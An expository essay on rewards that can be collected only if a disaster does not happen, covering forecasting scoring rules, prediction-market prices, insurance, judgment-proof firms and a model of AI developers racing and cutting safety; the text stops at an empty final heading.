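# Rewards that only survivors can collect: incentive problems in forecasting, insurance, liability and AI safety evaluation

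## The problem and the ideas needed to follow it

Money is one of the main ways to get people to predict honestly and act carefully. Forecasters earn more when their predictions prove accurate, and companies that injure people owe them damages. Both depend on settlement after the event, when somebody checks what happened, works out who owes what, and collects. A large enough disaster would destroy the people or institutions that settlement requires. Forecasters and companies can foresee this, so it affects what they do now, even if the disaster never comes.

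Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 10% chance that humanity will die out before 2100, and she bets $100 on it at generous odds. If humanity survives, she loses her $100 to the man who took the other side. If humanity dies out, she wins the bet, but she is dead, and so are the man and everyone who could have made him pay. Only he can ever collect, so the bet cannot leave her better off, however good her evidence was.

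A company with $2 billion of assets might own a chemical plant that could do $50 billion of harm in a very bad accident. If the victims sued, won and took everything the company has, they would still be $48 billion short. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof because it could owe more than it is able to pay. So the largest bill the directors have to fear when they set the safety budget is $2 billion.

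In both cases, money changes hands only if the disaster does not happen, or is small enough that courts and markets still work and debtors can still pay. A survival-conditional payoff is a reward or penalty that someone can pay or enforce only if the disaster does not happen. The disaster state covers the possible worlds in which the disaster happens, and the survival state covers the rest.

### What drops out of the calculation

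The condition affects the forecaster and the company differently. The forecaster gets nothing if the disaster happens, whether she reports 1% or 30%, so her report affects her payoff only if she survives. In that case a lower number always earns her more, so her best report does not depend on how likely she thinks the disaster is.

Metaculus is a website where people submit probabilities and earn points for accuracy. *Some global catastrophic risk estimates*, a forum post, reproduces a user's comment that the best strategy on the site's extinction question is to enter the lowest probability allowed, because survivors will award points for it, and if there are no survivors "no one will be interested in the outcome". The commenter was half joking, but the post suggests that some users took such advice quite seriously.

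The company's position is different because its spending changes the chance of disaster. The owners lose $2 billion if the plant blows up, so every improvement in safety reduces their expected loss, but they leave everyone else's losses out of the calculation. Suppose $30 million of new equipment would cut the chance of the accident from 2% to 1%. On average, the equipment would prevent $500 million of harm but save the company only $20 million, so a company that counts only its own money would not buy it.

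The company still has an incentive to avoid extinction, because its owners do not want to die. But an owner who is willing to take a small risk of death in return for a fortune imposes the same risk on eight billion other people, and pays nothing for doing so.

Forecasters may still be honest and companies careful, because people also act from conscience, curiosity and professional pride, which don't depend on settlement. By October 2025 about 1,800 people had answered the Metaculus question at issue, jzima's *Will humans go extinct before 2100?* (2017), and their combined forecast was 1%. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020) reports that Metaculus told users this question, unlike its others, could not reward them, and asked them to take part "in good faith". Many people will evidently answer without any prospect of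 reward, but a sincere forecast of 1% looks exactly the same as one chosen to maximise points.

### How forecasters earn their money

A prediction market is an exchange where people trade contracts on future events, which usually pay $1 if the event happens and nothing if it does not. After an outbreak of hantavirus on a cruise ship in early May 2026, contracts on Polymarket, one of the largest such exchanges, implied a 19% chance that the World Health Organization would declare a hantavirus pandemic that year, according to Scientific American's *How prediction markets could forecast the future of science* (2026). A contract therefore traded at 19 cents. Traders who believed the true chance was 30% would buy, expecting an average payout of 30 cents, while those who believed it was 5% could expect to profit by taking the other side. This trading pulls the price towards a figure that outsiders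 can read as a probability. As the first alarm faded, the figure fell to 5%, with about $14 million traded. Polymarket and its rival Kalshi now handle billions of dollars of trades a month, according to Asterisk's *Are Prediction Markets Good for Anything?* (2026).

The hantavirus contract works because in a pandemic there would still be officials to declare it, an exchange to pay the winners, and winners to spend the money. Extinction would leave none of these. On Manifold, a site where people trade in play money, the question *Will humanity go extinct before 2030?* resolves to NO if at least one human is alive on 1 January 2030. Its rules give no condition for resolving to YES. One participant in the discussion said that the great strength of prediction markets, the incentive to be accurate, becomes a weakness on such questions.

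Scoring rules do the same job without a second trader. The forecaster states a probability, and a formula turns that probability and the eventual outcome into a payment. A proper scoring rule is a formula under which the forecaster earns most, on average, by reporting the probability she believes. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) gives an example with a project that may succeed or fail. An analyst who puts the chance of success at 75%, and reports 75%, receives 93.75 if the project succeeds and 43.75 if it fails, which averages 81.25 on her own view of the odds. Suppose she exaggerates and reports 90%. The same formula then pays 99 or 19, and her average drops to 79. If she plays safe with 60%, it pays 84 or 64, and the average is again 79. (This assumes that she cares only about her average earnings. Someone who dislikes risk may shade her report even under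 a proper rule.)

The balance between those payments depends on the analyst collecting after a failure as well as after a success. In *Time preference effects in forecasting*, Hoga and Lehmann (2026) studied what happens when one outcome counts for more than the other. Their example is a forecaster of giant volcanic eruptions, who gets her score soon if the volcano erupts soon but may wait twenty years if it stays quiet. An impatient forecaster therefore cares more about her score if there is an early eruption, and does best by overstating the probability of one. Hoga and Lehmann found strong evidence in data from a real forecasting tournament that forecasters distort their predictions in this way.

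Extinction is the extreme case. A forecaster's score after the disaster counts for nothing, so the incentive is to understate the risk. Disasters that people survive create the opposite incentive. After a financial crash, the public remembers whoever predicted it and forgets the false alarms, which favours people who always predict disaster. The tournament evidence is about impatience, so it cannot show how much forecasters understate the risk of extinction, but it does make it hard to argue that they ignore whether a score counts more under one outcome than another.

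A harsher scoring formula does not help with extinction itself. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, recommend logarithmic scoring for tournaments on such risks, partly because it gives an infinitely bad score to a forecaster who calls an event impossible that then happens. This penalty is a real deterrent on questions about war or pandemics over the next three years, but if humanity goes extinct, nobody is left to apply it.

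### Insurance and limited liability

Insurance spreads losses over many people who are unlikely to suffer them at the same time. Suppose 10,000 households each own a $300,000 house in a region where one house in a thousand burns down each year. The insurer expects ten fires and $3 million of claims, so it can charge each household $300 a year, plus something for expenses and profit. This works only if the fires are separate accidents. If an earthquake flattened all 10,000 houses, the insurer would face $3 billion of claims with $3 million of premiums to pay them.

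Insurers prepare for moderate versions of that event by holding reserves and by buying their own cover from reinsurers, the companies that insure insurers. Reserves and reinsurance can cover losses only up to a limit. In this report, an uninsurable risk is a risk of harm so large that no insurer, company or court award could pay for it.

Insurance can also make people less careful, because someone else bears part of the loss. Economists call this moral hazard. A householder with full cover, for example, has less reason to replace old wiring. Insurers counter this by making customers pay the first part of any loss, or by charging less to those who take precautions. An insurer that covers a dangerous plant also has its own financial reasons to inspect the plant and price the danger. But it pays nothing above the policy limit, so it has no direct financial reason to prevent losses beyond that.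 If the company in the example bought $1 billion of liability cover, a total of $3 billion would be available to pay for a possible $50 billion of harm.

Limited liability is a legal rule that a company's owners can lose only what they invested. Someone who paid $1,000 for shares in the chemical company loses at most $1,000 after the accident, and the victims cannot take her house or savings to cover the missing $48 billion. The rule is useful because it lets thousands of strangers finance a railway or a drug trial without each of them risking ruin. It also means that shareholders keep all the profit from a gamble that goes well and bear only part of the loss from one that goes badly. People can also be judgment-proof without limited liability, such as a driver with no savings or insurance who causes a million-dollar crash.

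### How large a disaster has to be

Extinction is the clearest case, but for a company the problem begins with much smaller disasters. Suppose an accident did $10 billion of harm in one region, and the company responsible could pay only $2 billion before becoming insolvent. Its directors would have a financial reason to consider only that $2 billion, and could ignore the other $8 billion. Courts, banks and other firms would still be operating, so a forecaster who had bet on the accident would collect in full.

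A bigger disaster can cause the insurance market to collapse. When many insurers receive very large claims at once, some of them fail, and companies that bought cover in good faith find that nobody will pay their claims. This is an example of counterparty risk, the chance that whoever owes you money cannot or will not pay. In a disaster this large, even a prudent, well-insured company can be judgment-proof, and anyone holding a bet has reason to question whether the exchange will pay.

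A still larger disaster would also destroy the currency and the courts, and would begin to weaken the forecaster's incentives. For a few hours Polymarket offered a contract on whether a nuclear weapon would detonate by a given date. 404 Media's *Polymarket Pulls Bet on Nuclear Detonation in 2026* reported that it took close to a million dollars in trades before the company removed it. The exchange and the dollar would survive a single explosion far from any city, but an all-out war between nuclear powers might leave winners with claims in a worthless currency against a firm that no court could reach. A sensible buyer heavily discounts a payout after such a war, so the price understates the chance of a detonation, most of all one that is part of such a war. The discount also depends on where the buyer lives. A trader in Australia might expect local shops and courts to survive a war in the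 northern hemisphere, but the claim would still be in US dollars.

The last case is the death of everyone, after which no claim has any value to anyone. Metaculus hosts jzima's question on extinction and another on whether the human population will fall by at least 10% within some five-year period before 2100. Forecasters give the 10% fall a 33% chance and extinction a 1% chance. Most of that gap probably reflects what they believe, since there are many more ways to lose a tenth of humanity than to lose all of it. Some of it may arise because a 10% fall would leave most forecasters alive to receive their points. We can't tell from the two forecasts alone how much of the gap each explanation accounts for.

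### The anthropic shadow

One argument is that survival also distorts forecasts of disaster in a second way, which is easily confused with the first. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) point out in *Anthropic Shadow* that nobody can find in their own planet's history a catastrophe that killed all potential observers. They conclude that historical records make such events look rarer than they are.

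Their example is a volcanic eruption that has an even chance of happening in a given period and a 10% chance of leaving human survivors if it does. Among a thousand planets like Earth, five hundred would have no eruption, and people would survive on fifty of the five hundred that did. Of the 550 planets still inhabited, fifty would have an eruption in their past. Survivors estimating the chance of an eruption from these records would get one in eleven, while the true chance is one in two, 5.5 times as high.

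*Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (Thomas 2024) accepts the arithmetic but rejects the conclusion. It argues that when people's ancestors have survived a great many periods, that alone is evidence that deadly eruptions are probably rare. This evidence lowers their estimate by as much as the supposed correction raises it, so the observed frequency is a fair guide after all. Thomas compares the survivors to a man who tosses a coin many times to test whether it is biased, while his dog sometimes barks when it lands heads. Once the man has counted the heads, the dog's silence tells him nothing more about the coin. The reply looks right for long records, but it relies on a view about how people should reason from their own existence, which Thomas expects others to dispute.

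The incentive problem does not depend on how that argument is settled. The anthropic shadow, if it exists, is a bias in evidence, and better evidence can reduce it. For example, astronomers can count the asteroids now passing near Earth instead of relying on old craters. Survival-conditional payoffs bias rewards, so even a forecaster who knew the exact chance of a fatal eruption would earn more by reporting zero. Ćirković and colleagues are mainly concerned with natural hazards such as impacts and eruptions, and note that the distant past seldom yields statistics on human-made dangers. A new technology has hardly any record for survival to distort, but the incentive problem still applies because its developers and the people who forecast its effects are rewarded only if the world survives.

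## What the mathematics says about forecasts and prices

The analyst who stood to earn 93.75 or 43.75 for a forecast of 75% was working under the quadratic scoring rule, a popular proper rule. Armantier and Treich (2010), in *Eliciting Beliefs*, give the general formula. If q is the probability the forecaster reports, she receives 1 − (1 − q)² if the event happens and 1 − q² if it does not. (The analyst's payments are these amounts times 100.)

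Suppose she believes the probability is p. Her expected pay is

p[1 − (1 − q)²] + (1 − p)(1 − q²)

and a small increase in q changes it at the rate 2(p − q). That rate is positive while her report is below her belief and negative once it is above, so she earns most by reporting p.

If the event is human extinction, nobody will be there to receive the first payment, which leaves

(1 − p)(1 − q²).

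Her belief p affects only the first factor, the chance that she will be alive to collect, and her report q affects only the second, which is largest at q = 0. So she does best by reporting zero whether she thinks the risk is 1% or 90%, as she does for any belief below 100%.

A different proper scoring rule would not help. Armantier and Treich show that under any proper rule for a yes-or-no event, the payment made if the event does not happen falls as the reported probability rises. When that is the only payment anyone can collect, the lowest report always earns the most.

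However, the financial pressure to report zero is weak when the risk is small. A forecaster who believes the risk is 10% expects to earn 0.891 if she reports it honestly and 0.9 if she reports zero, so honesty costs her 1% of her pay. If she believes the risk is 1%, honesty costs her 0.01% of her pay, and a little professional pride would easily outweigh that. The logarithmic rule that Karger and colleagues recommend is more sensitive at low probabilities, which makes honesty more expensive on an extinction question. If we scale the two rules so that a report of 50% costs the same under both, a report of 1% costs about 36 times as much under the logarithmic rule.

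### When money still has some value after the disaster

Most disasters leave survivors who can spend money. Suppose a dollar after the disaster is worth v times as much to the forecaster as a dollar without it. Under any proper rule her best report is then

pv / (pv + 1 − p).

The table shows what this means for someone who believes the risk is 10%.

| Value of a dollar after the disaster (v) | Best report |
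|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 0.1 | 1.1% |
| 0.5 | 5.3% |
| 1 | 10% |
| 2 | 18.2% |

The last row describes a disaster that would leave the forecaster alive but poor, so each dollar would matter more to her. She would do best by overstating the risk.

Armantier and Treich tested a related effect in Ouagadougou, Burkina Faso, in June 2009. They had 301 people choose among payments that depended on the roll of two ten-sided dice. The quadratic rule set the payments, so each choice implied a probability for a given event. The rule paid at most 4,000 CFA francs, and some participants also got a bonus of 2,000 or 8,000 francs if the event occurred. A cautious person who will already be richer if the event occurs values extra money less in that case, so she should report a lower probability. The participants with bonuses did report significantly lower probabilities, even though they could calculate the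 odds and were certain to receive whatever they were owed. The effect was in the direction the theory predicts, but not always of the predicted size.

Statisticians call the remedy a no-stakes condition, which requires that the expert have no other stake in the event, so nobody can meet it on a question about their own death. Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld (1999), in *Separating Probability Elicitation from Utilities*, found that other stakes can distort an expert's answers under scoring rules, lotteries and promissory notes when her satisfaction does not rise in proportion to her money.

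If we knew v, we could use the formula to work out a forecaster's belief from their report. A report of 5.3% from someone with v = 0.5 implies a belief of 10%. But at v = 0 every belief leads to the same report, so we can't recover the belief from it. Even when v is above zero, bets alone won't reveal v. Baccelli (2015) shows this in *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, using a case from *Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971* (published 1987).

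Mr Smith's wife needs an operation that will either cure her or kill her. In Baccelli's version, Smith is a surgeon and believes her chances are even. If nothing would matter to him after her death, he would pay nothing for a bet that pays out when the operation fails, and an observer who inferred his beliefs from his bets would conclude that he thought failure impossible. If he would instead enjoy money half as much after her death, the observer would conclude that he put the chance of failure at one in three. A husband who did believe that, and whose enjoyment of money would not change, would make the same bets. To tell the two husbands apart, we would need something other than their choices, such as their answers to hypothetical questions.

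The problem can arise even when nobody dies. Baccelli also imagines a local expert who expects a certain candidate to win an election and thinks this would be such a catastrophe for her country that no winnings could console her. A foreigner who copied her bets would back the wrong candidate.

We can still learn something from the first husband's bets. Suppose he thinks his wife is twice as likely to recover within a month as to recover more slowly. Because he would care about the money in both cases, his bets on them would reveal that ratio, but not how likely he thinks she is to recover at all.

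### Prices of contracts on other events

Market traders can also collect only if they survive, so prices reflect the relative likelihood of events given survival.

Let S stand for survival until date T, when a contract pays. Let d be ordinary discounting, the fraction of a dollar that people would pay today for a certain and still useful dollar at T. If money is worthless after the disaster, then a dollar promised at T is worth d·P(S) today. A dollar promised at T only if some event E happens is worth d·P(E and S), since the buyer needs both the event and her survival. Dividing the second amount by the first gives

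P(E and S) / P(S) = P(E given S),

the probability of the event among the worlds that survive.

Suppose E is the signing of an arms-control treaty. Traders think there is an 80% chance of reaching date T without a war that destroys the financial system, and a 32% chance that governments will sign the treaty by then. They expect treaty and survival to go together, with a 30% chance of both and only a 2% chance of a treaty followed by the war. If d is 0.75, a dollar paid at T costs 60 cents today, and a dollar paid at T only if there is a treaty costs 22.5 cents. The ratio of these prices implies a 37.5% chance of a treaty, although every trader believes the chance is 32%.

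The 37.5 cents is a price in dollars at date T. The exchange shows this price if it pays interest on traders' money at the market rate, because 22.5 cents invested today would grow to 37.5 cents by T. An exchange that paid no interest would have trouble attracting these traders. A contract on the treaty and a contract against it together cost $1 and are certain to pay $1 at T, which is worth only 60 cents to the traders today.

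The contract against the treaty costs 62.5 cents, so the two prices add up to a dollar. These traders think the probability of ruin is one in five, but that probability doesn't appear in either price.

The error in the price depends on how closely the event is tied to survival. If the result of a football match has no connection with the war, the price of a bet on it is accurate however likely the war is. If E makes disaster more likely, the price is too low. For example, if the overall chance of survival is 80%, and an invasion has a 30% chance of happening and a 50% chance that civilisation survives it, a contract on the invasion would trade at 0.15/0.8, or about 19 cents instead of 30. The extreme case is a doom contract, which promises a fixed sum if a civilisation-ending disaster happens by a given date. E and S can never both be true, so the breakeven price, at which a buyer expects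 neither gain nor loss, is zero.

Suppose a contract pays $1 if a fair die lands on 4, 5 or 6, but the exchange cancels the trade and refunds the price if it lands on 1. The probability of a 4, 5 or 6 is 0.50, but the breakeven price is 60 cents, because the buyer wins on three of the five faces that don't trigger a refund. A separate 10% chance that the exchange cancels the trade whatever the die shows would not change the breakeven price, because that risk is the same for every face. For the same reason, the risk of war doesn't affect the price of the football bet.

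If extinction occurs, the buyer gets no refund, but she is no worse off than if she had kept the money in the bank, because she could not have used it there either. This comparison holds for savings she would have left untouched until T, but not for money she would otherwise have spent today.

### Why few traders could profit from the adjustment

A trader who understood this would have trouble buying contracts on events associated with survival, and selling contracts on events associated with disaster, before other traders caught on.

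A disaster affects a contract's price only if it arrives before the contract pays. Suppose there is an even chance that a president presses a button that launches missiles three weeks later, and a 10% chance that everyone dies if he does. A contract pays $1 on the day he presses it. For its value, 50 cents is a better estimate than the roughly 47 cents (0.45/0.95) that the formula gives when timing is ignored, because the winners would still have three weeks to spend the money.

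The potential profits are also small, because most contracts run for a year or less, and few people think the risk of extinction within a year is large. Suppose a trader puts the risk of a fatal AI disaster this year at 3%. She thinks a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, would slow AI development enough to cut that risk to 0.2%. An invasion contract that would otherwise be worth 9 cents is worth 9.3 cents to her, and a modest trading fee would cancel the difference. With a 30% risk over several years, the adjustment could be far larger.

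Often nobody knows whether the price is above or below the probability, and so which way to adjust it. A law on AI safety might pass because politicians are cautious, in which case they have probably taken other sensible steps and survival is more likely. It might equally pass because a dangerous race has frightened them. A war might raise the risk of a nuclear exchange while lowering some other risk.

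This matters more to people who read the prices than to traders. To work back from 37.5% to 32%, readers would have to know that the traders put survival at 80% overall and at about 94% if governments sign the treaty, and they cannot get either figure from the market.

### Prices on one date and prices across dates

*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) gives a more general version of the result that also allows for investors who dislike risk. In standard financial theory, an asset's price is the average, over possible futures, of its payment multiplied by what a dollar is worth to investors in that future, which economists call the stochastic discount factor. The price is therefore E[M × Y], where M is the stochastic discount factor, Y is the payment and E now means the average.

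Textbooks usually assume that M is always above zero, because otherwise an investor could get for free an asset that sometimes pays. Andrews and Farboodi point out that this assumption fails if humanity goes extinct, since a payment that nobody is alive to enjoy, such as a million dollars due after the last human dies, has no value.

Consider two assets that pay on the same date, one paying Y and the other Y′. The futures with M = 0 add nothing to either price. The probability that M is above zero multiplies both prices and cancels when we divide one by the other:

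price of Y / price of Y′ = E[M × Y given M > 0] / E[M × Y′ given M > 0].

So the ratio depends only on what investors believe about futures in which money still has value. It equals P(E given S) when Y pays a dollar if E happens, Y′ pays a dollar regardless, and a dollar is worth the same in every surviving future. If a dollar is worth more in some surviving futures than in others, prices can differ from probabilities. For example, a contract that pays out in an economic depression costs more than the probability of a depression alone would justify, because people especially want money then.

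For example, if investors' estimate of the risk of extinction before 2045 jumped from 1% to 20% and nothing else changed, ordinary and inflation-protected US government bonds maturing in 2045 would both lose about 19% of their value. The ratio of their prices would not change. Andrews and Farboodi use this as a check in their study of bond prices around the release of new AI models. If the ratio moves, a change in the probability of extinction cannot fully explain the price changes.

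Only prices that compare money at different dates can therefore reflect the chance of survival. The traders in the treaty example would pay just 60 cents today for a dollar at T, partly because they fear they may not live to spend it and partly because they are impatient. Another group of traders might see no risk of war, discount the future more heavily (d = 0.60), and believe the treaty has a 37.5% chance. They too would pay 60 cents for the dollar and 22.5 cents for the contract. Nobody could tell from these two prices which group was in the market.

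Expected growth causes the same confusion. With ordinary discounting of 3% a year, a constant 1% annual risk of extinction raises the interest rate on a long bond from about 3.1% to 4.1%. Faster growth also raises rates, because people who expect to be richer later have less reason to save. Under a common assumption about how quickly extra income loses its value, half a percentage point of extra growth would have the same effect as the 1% risk. In the model that Andrews and Farboodi use, M is zero both in extinction and in an economy so abundant that nobody needs another dollar, so the two look the same.

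### Why underestimates go uncorrected

The analysis so far assumes that traders are rational. Stuart Armstrong, in *Futarchy, Xrisks, and near misses*, thinks the bigger problem is that people are irrational about extreme risks and that markets do little to correct them. His argument applies even if everyone survives the disaster and the exchange pays every winner in full.

Suppose a disaster has a 2% chance of happening each year, and a contract pays $1 if it happens that year. If pessimistic traders push the price up to 5 cents, a buyer loses the full 5 cents in most years and an average of 3 cents a year. After ten years without a disaster, a pessimistic trader who bought one contract each year has lost 50 cents, while anyone who knew the true risk has made steady money selling to such traders. The pessimistic traders run short of funds or change their minds.

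If complacent traders push the price down to 1 cent, sellers lose money on average, because they collect 1 cent a year and owe an average of 2. But the chance of ten years without a disaster is 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%. In that case, sellers who underrate the risk by half profit every year, while a buyer who estimated it correctly loses every year and has a record no better than that of traders who overestimated it.

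If the disaster has a one in fifty chance of happening each year, it takes 35 years before the sellers are more likely than not to have faced it. If the chance is one in a thousand, it takes nearly 700 years.

Ten years without a catastrophe are weak evidence about the risk. An observer who starts out undecided between an annual risk of 2% and one of 0.1% should lower her probability for the 2% view only from 50% to 45%. Yet the sellers hold all the money that has changed hands. If traders judge each other by results, or by who has money left, the market will shift towards the low estimate by much more than the evidence warrants.

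A professional who understood this could keep buying at 1 cent and wait. She would need patient backers, since in most decades she would have no profit to show them. Spreading her money over many separate risks would help. With fifty independent regional disasters, each with a 2% annual chance, the probability that none happens is about 36% in one year and 13% over two, so traders who underrated all of them would soon discover their mistake. Traders can't learn this way about a single global disaster, which is why Armstrong would prefer markets on near misses, such as accidents in biological laboratories.

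The argument is that the market lacks a way to correct traders who underestimate the risk. This does no harm if traders judge the risk correctly from the start, but if they start out complacent, we should not expect the market to correct them in time.

### Whether forecasters' own lives are incentive enough

An obvious objection is that forecasters do not want to die. If accurate forecasts help to prevent extinction, forecasters have a far better reason to be careful than a few dollars or points. Manifold's *If humanity survives this century, what beta will we retroactively assign*, a market on the chance of surviving until 2100, concedes in its description that people already have "a very strong incentive to provide accurate information" when it may avert destruction.

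The objection is strongest when the forecaster trusts whoever will use her number. If a government shares her goals and will weigh the risk sensibly, misleading it can only make its decisions worse. Reporting an honest 1% barely lowers her score under the quadratic rule, so even a small wish to be useful should be enough to make her do so.

But a forecaster who wants to survive has a reason to give the number with the best effects, which may not be the number she believes. Karger and colleagues consider policymakers who ignore any risk below some threshold, say 1%. A forecaster who believes the risk is 0.5% would then have a reason to say 1%, because doing so could save lives. Karger and colleagues expect the people who see the danger as imminent to be the most eager to overstate it, and to deny doing so. They advise keeping the forecasts honest and educating the policymakers, because forecasters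 with a reputation for exaggeration would lose their credibility.

The survival motive is also weaker than it looks, because a researcher's work protects everybody but she receives only her own share of the benefit. Suppose months of careful work would reduce the chance of extinction by one in a million, and she values her life at $10 million. The work is worth $10 to her. At the same value per life, it is worth $80 billion to the world's eight billion people. She may do the work anyway because she cares about those people, but then her motive is mainly altruism rather than her own survival.

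Armantier and Treich's experiment offers some evidence on what people do without a reward for accuracy. One group in Ouagadougou received a flat 3,000 CFA francs. Their answers were less biased but noisier than those of people whose pay depended on their answers. This partly supports the objection, since people with no money at stake had no reason to shade their answers and mostly did not. The noise suggests that they also took less care, but the questions were about dice, and people may take more care with questions about the fate of the world.

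Karger and colleagues think the ideal forecaster for these questions would combine "a burning desire to preserve sentient life" with an almost monastic commitment to accuracy. They admit that few people fit this description, and propose testing different combinations of mission, public recognition and money as incentives.

Even if every forecaster were sincere, it would still be hard to know whom to believe. On ordinary questions, traders who have been right before have more influence on a market because they have more money to bet, and a scoring rule builds up a record that others can check. Survival, by contrast, rewards all forecasters equally. Suppose two experts have each spent ten years studying the same threat, and one puts the risk of extinction this century at 0.1% while the other puts it at 20%. Both are honest and want to live. If humanity reaches 2100, that won't show either figure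 to be wrong, and a government that has to choose between them now can only look at their arguments, their credentials and their forecasting records on other questions.

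## What the mathematics says about care and risk-taking

In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) worked out how much judgment-proof companies choose to spend on safety.

Let x be what the company spends on care, p(x) the chance of an accident at that level of spending, and H the harm an accident would do. Each extra dollar of care lowers the risk by less than the dollar before it. Society bears both the cost of the care and the harm, so the best level of care is the one that minimises

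x + p(x)H.

Now suppose the company must pay for any harm it causes, even if it was not careless. Lawyers call this strict liability. A company with assets of A cannot pay more than A, so it minimises

x + p(x) · min(H, A),

where min(H, A) is the smaller of the two amounts. If A is at least as large as H, the two expressions are the same and the company's cheapest choice is also the best one for society. If A is smaller, the company stops spending too early, like the chemical company that would not buy the safety equipment.

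Suppose an accident would do $1 trillion of harm, and there are three possible levels of care. The last three columns of the table show the cost of care plus the average loss from accidents in a year.

| Spending on care | Chance of an accident | Cost to society | Cost to a firm with $100 billion | Cost to a firm with $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2% | $20 billion | $2 billion | $20 million |
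| $50 million | 1% | $10.05 billion | $1.05 billion | $60 million |
| $1 billion | 0.5% | $6 billion | $1.5 billion | $1.005 billion |

Society does best if the firm spends $1 billion. The larger firm does best by spending $50 million, and the smaller one by spending nothing. By spending nothing instead of $50 million, the smaller firm saves $40 million and adds $10 billion to the average harm.

A firm would need more than $5 billion in assets before the $50 million was worth paying, and more than $190 billion before it chose to spend $1 billion. Shavell proves that, in general, owners with very few assets take no care, and that above a certain point their care rises with their assets.

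Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work*, asked which AI developers could pay a $20 billion award. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, concluded that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon easily could, since each had net assets in the hundreds of billions, but that several smaller developers probably could not. An award of $1 trillion would exceed the net assets of any of those four companies.

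The same arithmetic applies to whether a firm takes on a dangerous project at all. The smaller firm in the table would run its plant for a profit of $25 million a year, because its own average loss is $20 million, even though the average harm is $20 billion.

A negligence rule, under which a firm owes nothing if it took the care the court considers adequate, does somewhat better on care. If the court requires $1 billion of care, the larger firm chooses the safest option, because spending $1 billion is better than the $1.05 billion it expects to lose if it spends $50 million. The smaller firm still spends nothing. But a firm that meets the standard pays nothing towards the remaining $5 billion of average harm, so too many such projects go ahead. The court also has to know how much care is enough.

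Shavell treats the harm as a fixed amount. If care could also make an accident less severe, the firms would have even less reason to take the care society needs. An emergency plan that cut the harm from $1 trillion to $500 billion would save neither firm any money, because either sum would bankrupt it.

There is evidence that real firms behave this way. In 2001 Texas began to require oil and gas drillers to insure against damage they could not afford, and Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, found that small firms' environmental records then improved substantially. Large drillers' violations of water protection rules hardly changed, according to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019). Some of the improvement came from small firms drilling less or closing down, so greater care does not explain all of it.

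### Why no court award can deter extinction

If an accident hurt only other people, the smaller firm's owners would keep their $1 billion without liability and lose it with liability, so liability gives them at least some reason to take care. But if an accident killed everyone, the owners would lose the $1 billion whether or not they were liable, so liability gives them no further reason to prevent it.

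A larger award would make no difference, because the firm still could not pay more than it owns. With an ordinary judgment-proof firm, lawmakers can get around this by also making a richer party liable, such as a parent company. After extinction, no court could make the parent company pay either.

The owners still have their own reasons to avoid extinction. If L is the value they place on everything they would lose, they minimise x + p(x)L, so how much care they take depends on L.

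### What owners lose without a court

When a firm goes bankrupt, its owners lose its future profits as well as its assets. Suppose the smaller firm has $1 billion in assets and expects future profits worth $9 billion today. An accident that bankrupted it would cost the owners $10 billion, enough to make them spend $50 million on care.

Trout describes work on this motive by the economists Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric, who found that a firm may take even more care than society needs when an accident is the main threat to its survival. When the main threat is poor profits, it may take less care than Shavell's model predicts. For example, suppose spending the $50 million would raise the smaller firm's chance of running out of cash by two percentage points. With $10 billion at stake, that would cost the owners $200 million on average, while the lower risk of an accident would save them only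 $100 million.

Managers have less to lose than owners if they expect to leave within a few years. If the chance of an accident is 1% a year, a chief executive who stays for four years has a 96% chance of leaving before one happens.

Owners and managers would also die in an extinction. Taleb and Sandis (2013), in *The Skin In The Game Heuristic for Protection Against Tail Events*, argue that people who expose others to a risk should always share it. They praise Hammurabi's code, which condemned a builder to death if his house collapsed and killed its owner, as "the best risk-management rule ever". Anyone who builds a technology that could kill everyone already faces that penalty.

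But it may not be enough. Someone who would pay $10 million to avoid a 1% chance of death values her life at $1 billion. Ten such owners would raise the smaller firm's stake by $10 billion to $20 billion, still far below the $190 billion needed to make them spend $1 billion on care. Society would want even more care, because everyone else's lives are at risk too.

### When a rival would take the risk anyway

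A firm's own care often still matters when its rivals are careless. Suppose ten firms each have an independent 2% chance of causing the same disaster. If one of them cuts its risk to 1%, the overall chance of disaster falls by about 0.8 percentage points, compared with 1 point if it had no rivals. Care loses much more of its value if it slows the firm down and a less careful rival finishes first.

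*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between teams trying to build the first powerful AI. Each of n teams has a capability between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

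A team receives 1 if it wins and its AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever caused it. If a rival's AI works, the team receives 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. All the teams then choose the same s, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth se more to the team than letting a rival win, so the gain is εse/μ. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case it has made its own AI more dangerous, which costs it ε/n on average. The teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost, which gives

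s = μ/(en),

or full safety if this comes to more than 1.

With two teams, μ = 1 and e = 1, safety is 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, it is 80%. Halving the enmity, e, reduces the chance of disaster to zero with two teams and to 60% with five.

Every team in this model suffers fully from a disaster, so none is judgment-proof. They take the risk because each gains from getting ahead, and all end up worse off than if they had agreed to be careful.

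Armstrong and colleagues also found that the race is more dangerous when teams know more about their capabilities. In a race between two teams with e = 1 and μ = 2, capability matters more than cutting corners. There is no risk of disaster if neither team knows anyone's capability. The risk is 33% if each team knows only its own capability, because a weak team takes chances to compensate. It is 42% if both capabilities are public, because the leader takes chances when the other team is close behind.

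Nobody can measure μ or e for a real industry, so these percentages are only illustrations. The model also leaves out agreements between teams, which Armstrong and colleagues suggest as a way to avoid the race. The finding that more teams make the race more dangerous has an exception. When each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal, more teams can make the race safer, because the winner is less likely to be a weak team.

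### Prizes that only survivors collect

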